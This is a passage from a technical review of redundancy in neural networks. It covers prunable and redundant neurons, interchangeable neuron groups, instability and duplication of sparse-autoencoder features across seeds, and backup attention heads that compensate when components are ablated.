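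In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a neuron prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if its activation is a linear combination of other activations in the layer. To show that neither property implies the other, they double a network's width in three ways that preserve its output exactly. Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $\theta$ its outgoing weights, $v$ a set of unrelated activations and $k$ a large constant.

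| Wider layer | Outgoing weights | More prunable neurons? | More linearly predictable neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$, $h$ | $\theta$, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| $h$, $v$ | $\theta$, 0 | Yes | No |
| $h$, $h$ | $(\theta + k)/2$, $(\theta - k)/2$ | No | Yes |

With $\theta = 1$ and $k = 99$, the weights in the last row are 50 and −49. If both copies have an activation of 1, together they contribute 50 − 49 = 1. Deleting the second copy without adjusting the first raises the contribution to 50.

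Casper and colleagues measured prunability in trained networks by switching off random sets of neurons and estimating how many they could switch off before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To measure linear redundancy, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of a layer's variance and treated the remaining dimensions as redundant. They varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter to four times the standard size. In all but two settings, doubling the width more than doubled both the number of prunable neurons and the number of redundant dimensions.

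When Casper and colleagues changed only the variance of the starting weights in AlexNet, the networks developed more of one kind of neuron and fewer of the other. Both kinds also appeared in networks that had memorised random labels, so their presence doesn't show that a network has learned a simple rule.

Like CKA, the 95% threshold is sensitive to the relative scale of the neurons. If $a$ is scaled by 10 in the two-bit network and the activations are not standardised, one neuron counts as redundant even though neither neuron's activation gives any information about the other's.

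### Groups that share a signal

Redundancy can also be spread over so many neurons that no single one can be predicted accurately from the rest. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons that all carry the same signal, each with independent noise of the same variance as the signal. CKA between any two of them is only 0.25, and the other 199 together predict only about half of a neuron's variance. But averaging 100 neurons cuts the noise variance to a hundredth, so either half of the layer can supply the signal.

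Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found a version of this with much weaker noise. They kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and tested the network without retraining it. If the group was larger than a critical size, the network still classified nearly all the training data correctly.

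| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical group size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

A linear map from a group of this size reproduced the whole layer with an $R^2$ close to 1. The small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. As the group grew further, the gap between its test error and that of an ensemble of networks shrank as one over the square root of the group's size, as expected from averaging independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call these interchangeable groups clones. The groups are nearly identical to one another, but the neurons within a group can all differ. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, a 2025 paper, instead describes the finding as groups of nearly identical neurons.

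The last column shows the estimated number of coordinates needed to describe the layer's responses if any nonlinear description is allowed. This number is far below the critical group size, so in principle much more of the layer can be recovered than the existing output weights can use from a random group of neurons.

Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay to zero training error. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the clones did so over the next 20 epochs, while test error fell slightly. A ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer still misclassified about 8% of its ImageNet training images and had no clones, even among groups of 4,096 neurons. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay had only a modest effect on prunable and redundant neurons. The two results are compatible because Doimo and colleagues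 set a stricter standard, which requires the leftover differences to behave like independent noise.

### Random subsets of a pretrained layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, also kept random subsets of neurons, but trained a new linear probe on each subset, usually for a task other than the one the network had learned. Their measure of diffused redundancy is the share of neurons one can discard at random while the probe keeps a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the accuracy it would have with the full layer:

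$$\mathrm{DR} = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest number of random neurons that is enough}}{\text{number of neurons in the layer}}$$

They estimated it from five random subsets at each of a few sizes. The results below are for $\delta = 0.9$ and the penultimate layers of networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
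| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The same layer of ResNet50 can be highly redundant for one task and hardly redundant for another. About 200 neurons are enough for CIFAR-10, but classifying 102 kinds of flowers takes about 1,600.

CKA does not detect this difference. Nanda and colleagues computed it between random subsets of neurons and the full layer, and the curves looked much the same across image datasets. In a ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks, 10% of the neurons were enough for a CKA above 0.9. A likely reason is that a small subset already captures the strongest directions, while telling similar flowers apart also depends on weaker ones. With more than about 20% of the neurons, a random subset did roughly as well as the same number of top principal components.

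Networks could also lose more neurons if they had been trained adversarially or on the larger ImageNet21k dataset. Width mattered too. A ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its penultimate layer needed about 90% of them. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made almost no difference at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, and a penalty on correlated neurons had almost no effect either, though both might be expected to spread information more widely.

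The redundancy in Nanda and colleagues' ResNet50 seems to contradict the absence of clones in the other ResNet50, since both networks were trained on ImageNet. However, Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe, which can reweight the remaining neurons, and their threshold of $\delta = 0.9$ allows a sizeable drop in performance. Doimo and colleagues kept the original output weights and also required the errors to be independent.

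The tolerance can also hide large losses on individual classes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a probe that was equally accurate on all of them could fail completely on one and still keep 90% of its accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the losses fell mostly on a few classes.

### Information shared between neurons

Linear probes can't detect the redundancy in $a$, $b$ and $a$ XOR $b$. Mutual information can, because it measures how many bits one variable reveals about another, however complicated the relation is. But the total number of bits doesn't show how the information is distributed across the neurons. Partial information decomposition splits the total into parts, and *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) applies it to classifiers. With two neurons, information about the label can be unique to one neuron,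 redundant (available from either) or synergistic (available only from both together). The paper's example of synergy is an encrypted message and its key.

Ordinary mutual information gives only a difference between two of these parts:

$$I(T{:}S_1,S_2) - I(T{:}S_1) - I(T{:}S_2) = \text{synergy} - \text{redundancy}$$

Suppose the target $T$ consists of two bits, $c$ and $a$ XOR $b$. One neuron encodes $(c, a)$ as one of four activation levels, and another encodes $(c, b)$ in the same way. Together they reveal both bits of the target, and each alone reveals only $c$, so the difference is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Intuitively, though, $c$ is redundant and $a$ XOR $b$ is synergistic. Separating redundancy from synergy requires adding a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several.

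Ehrlich and colleagues summarise the result as representational complexity, the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the label. It ranges from 1, when single neurons supply all the information, to the total number of neurons, when only the full set reveals anything. In networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and over the course of training. Label information became easier to read from a few neurons, but not necessarily more redundant, because ten copies of one neuron have a complexity of 1, and so do ten neurons that each hold a different piece of the label.

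The method has two practical limits. The number of possible parts rises from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six, so larger layers require sampling or grouping. The activations must also have limited precision. An ordinary network almost never gives two different images exactly the same activations, so a layer formally keeps all information about its input. If a single neuron had a different value for every test image, it would determine all the other neurons, and they would all count as recoverable. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid this by training networks whose activations can take only a few values.

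### Masked CKA

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, asked whether some features are more redundant than others. They studied 10,000 features, each a learned direction in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50. They call a feature complex if a linear probe can read it only from late layers, whereas Chen and colleagues use "feature complexity" for a count. Features for colours, such as those of grass and sky, were simple, while those for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

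To measure redundancy, they computed CKA between one feature's values $z$ and the layer's activations $X$ on 2,000 images, then repeated this after masking random neurons:

$$\text{redundancy}(z) = \frac{\text{average CKA}(X_{\text{masked}},\, z)}{\mathrm{CKA}(X, z)}$$

The score is the average of the results from masking 10%, 50% and 90% of the neurons. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that many neurons carry the feature, and a low score that only a few do. Complex features had lower scores.

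The score is hard to interpret, however, because it can be the same for a feature in one neuron and a feature spread over a whole layer. Suppose a large layer has independent neurons with equal variance, and the feature is the activation of one of them. A mask that keeps a share $s$ of the neurons keeps the feature with probability $s$, but CKA then rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{s}$ because fewer irrelevant neurons remain. The average ratio is therefore $\sqrt{s}$. Over the three masks this gives (0.95 + 0.71 + 0.32)/3 = 0.66, although nothing in the layer duplicates the feature. The sum of all the neurons also scores 0.66, although reading it exactly requires every neuron.

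The redundancy score also depends on the scale of the neurons. In the two-bit network with $a$ scaled by 10, CKA between the layer and $b$ is 0.01. Masking the neuron for $a$ raises it to 1, a ratio of 100, and masking the neuron for $b$ lowers it to 0. Averaging the ratios 100 and 0 gives $b$ a redundancy of 50, compared with 0.5 for $a$, although exactly one neuron carries each bit. Predicting $z$ from the unmasked neurons by linear regression would avoid this, because $R^2$ would be 1 if the relevant neuron remained and 0 if it didn't, whatever the scale.

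Complex features may therefore score lower because fewer neurons carry them, because they differ in strength from simple ones, or for both reasons. Fel and colleagues' deletion experiment is more direct evidence that the network relies on them. Most complex features contributed little to the output individually, but removing more of them together noticeably lowered accuracy.

### Layers that resemble their input

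Whole layers can be redundant too. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector for every token (a word or part of a word). If the vector hardly changes, the layer appears to do little. A common measure of this change is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after the layer, averaged over tokens.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies some late layers (layers 23 to 28 in one case) as idle because their cosine similarity to adjacent layers exceeds 95%. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference from CKA in *No Free Efficiency*. They trained image classifiers on a small set of especially valuable images and compared them with equally accurate classifiers trained on a larger set of less valuable ones. The late layers of the first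 group were more alike, which they interpret as a sign that successive layers refine the features less.

As supporting evidence, Liu and colleagues report that the first group's features had fewer effective dimensions, for example 75 instead of 265 on TinyImageNet. But that estimate squares the variances, as CKA does, so a few strong directions could produce both results. Nguyen and colleagues found blocks of similar layers that disappeared without a few dominant images, which is a reason to test such layers by removing them.

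A small change to the vector can matter a lot. If a layer changes it from (10, 0) to (10, 1), the cosine is 0.995, but removing the layer deletes everything in the second entry. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs and any small positive score, there is a Transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero. In their construction, later layers amplify the small change, while other layers make large changes that have no effect on the answer.

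They then removed single layers from three language models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Larger changes to the vector tended to go with larger losses, but the correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, so the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. When a layer's rank among 28 had to be exactly right, the score was wrong in 93.8% of cases, slightly better than the 96.4% expected from random guessing. Counting only substantial errors, it was wrong in 53.6% of cases.

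Losses also depended on the task:

| Removed layer | Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, layer 16 | Average of ten datasets | −66% |
| OLMo, layer 14 | Mathematics (MathInstruct) | about −41% |
| OLMo, layer 14 | Programming (CodeAlpaca) | about −1% |
| Mistral, layer 23 | Mathematics (MathInstruct) | about +25% |
| Mistral, layer 23 | Programming (CodeAlpaca) | about −6% |

The cosine score rated OLMo's layer 16 as unimportant. It also ranked the layers in nearly the same order for every dataset, which is why He and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task.

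Hinostroza and colleagues also revisited a claim by Gromov and colleagues that reasoning tasks need more layers than factual ones, which was based on removing layers with high cosine similarity. In LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell quickly under that procedure. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead removed the layers whose loss hurt performance least on the task's training set, accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, so at least some of the apparent need for every layer came from how the layers were chosen.

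The 22% are redundant only for HellaSwag, because the selection used that task. Hinostroza and colleagues also tried to choose layers for general use. Their method did better than the alternatives but was sensitive to the dataset used for the selection. They tested no models newer than 2024, so it is unclear how well cosine similarity predicts losses in current models.

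## Counting features: rotated copies and learned dictionaries

To count the features a network has learned, we need a rule for when two features count as one. The tests so far checked whether one feature can replace another after we transform the activations. We can instead compare features after transforming the input. If we swap the two bits of every input to the two-bit network, neurons 1 and 2 swap activations. The neurons are the same up to a change of the input, but neither can replace the other, because one depends on $a$ and the other on $b$.

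### Families of rotated detectors

Image classifiers contain many neurons related in this way. InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, has a family of ten curve detectors, each for a different angle, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. If we rotate an image that activates one of them, the others respond in turn. Equivariance means that transforming the input has the same effect on a layer as rearranging its neurons:

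$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ lists the ten activations at one point of the image $x$. On the left, $g$ rotates the image around that point. On the right, $g$ moves each activation to the detector for the new angle.

| Change to the image | Example of a family in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Curve detectors |
| Change of size | Circle detectors, small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers |
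| Change of hue | Detectors for one colour surrounded by the opposite colour |
| Horizontal flip | Detectors for dog snouts facing left and right |

If one curve detector replaced another, the next layer would receive the wrong angle for every curve. A method that merges neurons with similar weights or activations should therefore keep all ten detectors.

The weights between such families repeat. If $T$ rotates every detector to the next angle, the weights from detector $a$ to detector $b$ in a later layer approximately satisfy

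$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Curves at the same angle excite a late detector, and curves at the opposite angle inhibit it. In simplified numbers:

| Late detector | Early, 0° | Early, 90° | Early, 180° | Early, 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
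| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, so four numbers determine all 16. In the real network each entry is a small grid of weights, and the grid rotates too.

Convolution already imposes this rule for shifts, because a filter uses the same weights at every position. We usually count a channel as one feature even though it repeats the same computation across the image. Counting the ten curve detectors as one extends that convention from shifts to rotations. This makes the network easier to describe, but it doesn't mean nine of the ten are redundant.

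The description can also miss exceptions. Olah and colleagues note that some families lack a member, and that one unit may have slightly different connections from the rest. They found the families by looking through neurons, and chose the curve detectors in the example for their clean weights. As a check, they trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. The network classified images badly, which they attributed to a lack of tuning, but it learned similar curve and boundary detectors.

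### What an SAE is trained to do

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers often count directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. Each entry $i$ in its dictionary has a direction $d_i$ in the layer's activation space and an activation $f_i(x)\geq 0$, which the SAE computes from the layer's activations $x$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

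The first term is the reconstruction error, where $b$ is a learned constant vector. The second penalises the use of many entries at once, for example by adding up their activations, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. The directions usually have length 1, which rules out rescaled copies.

This objective does not require an entry to correspond to one thing the network computes, and the researcher chooses the number of entries in advance.

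### Duplicates, splitting and absorption

Two entries can have similar directions but fire on different inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found an example in a dictionary of about 65,000 entries for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One entry fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their directions is 0.74, but both fire at only 7 of the 366 positions where at least one does. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the activations at positions where neither entry was active. The two additions changed the output in nearly the same way, with a cosine of 0.94 between their effects. They call this pattern sharding.

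Their explanation is that sparsity discourages entries from firing together but not from sharing a direction. If two entries always fire together, merging them reduces the number of active entries. This argument doesn't cover every penalty. If $S$ adds up activations, two exact copies with activation 1 receive the same penalty as one entry with activation 2.

Zhang and Wang counted pairs of entries with a cosine of at least 0.7 in more than 600 dictionaries. In the median dictionary, entries in the top quarter by share of total activation averaged 1.64 times as many such partners as the average active entry. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the paired entries are not strictly copies. But their similarity is far above chance, since two random directions in a layer of 768 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

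Entries can also split as the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example in which an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three in a larger dictionary. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions at right angles. A dictionary with six entries uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one. The sum of the activations also falls from 2 (1 for each entry) to 1.41, the length of the combined vector. Penalties on the number of active entries and on the sum of their activations therefore both favour nine entries, although the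 network uses six features.

In absorption, a specific entry takes over part of a general entry's role. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe an entry for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. If the direction for "lion" already includes the initial-L component, activating the general entry as well would only add to the penalty. Anyone who interprets the general entry as a detector of initial Ls will then miss exceptions such as "lion".

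In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute both splitting and absorption to training that optimises each sample separately, which lets the SAE assign the same underlying feature to different entries on different samples. They add a term to the objective that encourages consistency across samples.

### One circle or seven weekdays

Several dictionary entries can also share a feature with more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be separable in this sense, but a circle is not, because each horizontal coordinate allows at most two vertical ones.

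An SAE with two entries for a circle would often need both at once, and since activations can't be negative, it could reconstruct only the points between their directions. Sparsity favours many entries around the circle, each covering a short arc. With eight evenly spaced directions, one active entry reproduces any point on a circle of radius 1 with a squared error of at most 0.15. With 16 directions, the maximum falls to 0.04. A larger dictionary can always use more entries to reduce this error, even though the network has only one circle.

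Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping entries with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. To see whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

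In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those for the other day. The circle found through the SAE also worked in Mistral, though slightly less well than one fitted directly to the task.

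This shows that the models use the plane of the circle, but not that they use every point on the circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activation around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations in later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. A later layer's sensitivity to small changes had seven minima, one for each day.

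They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested after finding that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but steering outside it by the same distance changed the prediction by one to two hours.

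So a dictionary with seven entries, one per weekday, may describe this feature quite well, although it leaves out the order of the days. A circular arrangement alone doesn't establish whether there is one continuous feature or seven separate ones.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a complete list of indivisible features. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching. Unlike stitching between networks, SAE stitching needs no trained map, because both dictionaries describe the same activation space.

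An inserted entry that lowers the error supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error makes the combined dictionary add the same information twice. In GPT-2, entries whose cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the others tended to raise it. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 entries of the next smaller one.

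The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. To test whether the entries of larger ones could be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It reconstructed the direction for Albert Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE entries used for a direction, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching original entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

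However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also covers only the directions, so it doesn't show whether later layers treat Einstein as a combination. One could test this by adding the combined parts to the activations and comparing the effect with that of the original direction.

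### Different seeds

A dictionary also depends on the SAE's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries from different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired entries across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the others. Two dictionaries with 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30%.

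Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored well, but its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated. A sensible description of an entry is therefore not evidence that another run would find it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each dictionary entry is to reappear. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) used three seeds on the smaller Pythia-70m. Both looked only for a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

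| Study and model | Entries | Active per input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 52% reappear in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64 | 64% reappear in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 128 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 256 | 3% |

All three studies found less agreement when more entries could be active at once. The last row exaggerates the effect because most entries in that dictionary hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% reappeared. Longer training helped, but in GPT-2 about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, the error can level off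 while directions from different seeds match hardly better than random ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should always report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

Stable entries, the ones that reappear, matter more to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to compensate for unstable ones firing less often, and still found that removing the unstable ones did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Unstable entries more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

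Unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but the subspaces they spanned were similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed. Entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but different seeds found a similar plane.

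Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 entries most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The brief training made some entries less stable again, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

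Lim and colleagues found that the more similar an entry was to its ten nearest neighbours, the more likely it was to reappear in another run. This similarity was the best single predictor of reappearance. They had expected the opposite, because another run could divide up a crowded region differently. Matched entries also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for second-best matches. The matches were therefore not chance results of having many entries close together.

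### A flawed dictionary or no single list

These results have two possible interpretations. The network may have a definite list of features that SAEs recover imperfectly, with duplicates and gaps, or it may have no such list, so that several dictionaries describe it equally well.

The artificial data show that disagreement between seeds doesn't rule out a definite list. The 20 features in the plane existed, and the SAEs failed to find them. The kind of SAE also matters. On the same layer of GPT-2, only 0.3% of entries were unstable with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations, compared with 10% for TopK at similar sparsity. The network was the same in both cases, so much of the instability must come from the SAE. (The more stable SAE also explained less variance, 83% instead of 89%.)

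Agreement between seeds doesn't establish a definite list either. In the example with colours and shapes, every seed could produce the same nine combinations because the objective favours them. A dictionary with stable entries and no duplicates could therefore still misrepresent what the network uses.

The case against a single list is strongest for features with several dimensions. If later layers use every position on a circle, any set of directions around it is as correct as a rotated copy, just as the four neurons on a ring worked equally well at any angle. Listing the plane as a single item, as Engels and colleagues propose, would make the list definite, but its items would no longer be single directions.

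Comparing directions can't establish whether features are functionally equivalent. Directions with high cosine similarity can still differ in ways that affect later layers, as they did for some Transformer layers, and very different directions can have the same effect if later layers don't use what distinguishes them.

Interventions on the activations could separate the readings:

| Intervention | Result that points to a flawed dictionary | Result that points to no single list of directions |
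|---|---|---|
| Add two similar directions separately and compare the changes in output | The effects are the same, so two entries stand for one feature | Not informative |
| Replace an entry's contribution with that of its partner from another seed | The output changes, and one entry predicts the network's behaviour better | The output stays the same although the directions differ |
| Rotate the directions within a subspace that all seeds find | Some directions have distinct effects and others only blend them | No direction stands out |

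Zhang and Wang's experiment with "the" and possessives is an example of the first intervention. It suggests that the dictionary is redundant, but it covers only one pair of entries and one type of prompt. Gupta and colleagues' experiment is close to the last intervention. They found seven preferred positions in the weekday plane, so the network distinguishes particular states there. Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable entries and compared the subspaces they span, but removal measures how much an entry matters, not whether entries from different seeds do the same thing.

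*PhysSAE* (2026) offers some hope that causal conclusions can survive changes in the dictionary. In networks trained to solve physical equations, directions from different SAE seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of how localised causal effects are was stable across separately trained networks. That comparison varies the network's seed, whereas testing the effect of the dictionary requires varying the SAE's seed while keeping the network fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark, still under review, that does this by removing and substituting matched entries.

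## Explaining a network with interchangeable parts

To explain a network, researchers often remove a component, compute a statistic of its activations, or look for an algorithm that fits its behaviour. Each method can lead them to a conclusion that follows only if an extra assumption holds, and redundancy can make that assumption false.

### "Removing it changed nothing, so it does nothing"

The extra premise is that removing a component changes the output whenever the component contributes to it. This premise fails if something else can supply the same contribution.

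Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both compute the bit $a$, and later layers turn their activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ into

$$\text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

With $a = 1$, both activations are 1 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If we set either activation to zero, the output is still 1 − 0 = 1. If we set both to zero, it falls to 0. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would see no effect and conclude that neither neuron does anything.

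Both of these neurons are active all along, but a backup can also be inactive in the intact network. Suppose neuron 1 computes $a$, neuron 2 sits in a later layer and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - h_1)$, neuron 3 is always 0, and the output is the sum of all three. With $a = 1$:

| Removed | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
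| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

On this input, neurons 2 and 3 have the same activation and outgoing weight in the intact network, and removing either has no effect. The difference between them appears only when neuron 1 is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such cases exist. A score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model therefore cannot reliably distinguish an inactive backup from a useless component.

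### Backup heads in language models

Many of these experiments concern attention heads, the parts of a Transformer layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds its result to the running vector, and a linear readout turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the final vector is a sum, one can calculate each head's direct contribution to a logit, separate from its influence on later layers.

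In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer is "Mary", and three "name mover" heads copy that name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these three, they discovered backup heads that took over much of the copying. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed whole layers from another model answering questions about facts, and named it the Hydra effect.

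Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as how much of a head's direct contribution the output keeps when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

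Gong and colleagues repeated the name mover experiment. Removing all three heads reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs shrank the gap by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does preserve part of the gap.

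*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the same kind of compensation in an image model. The study compares removing a block with making random changes of the same size, and finds that the compensation depends on what the block computed.

### Repair without a replacement

Not all self-repair comes from backups. Before the readout, a Transformer divides the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. (LayerNorm, one common version of this step, first subtracts the mean of the entries.) Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. If $S'$ is the new divisor and the removal changes the head's direct contribution by $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$, then without any other change in the network

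$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

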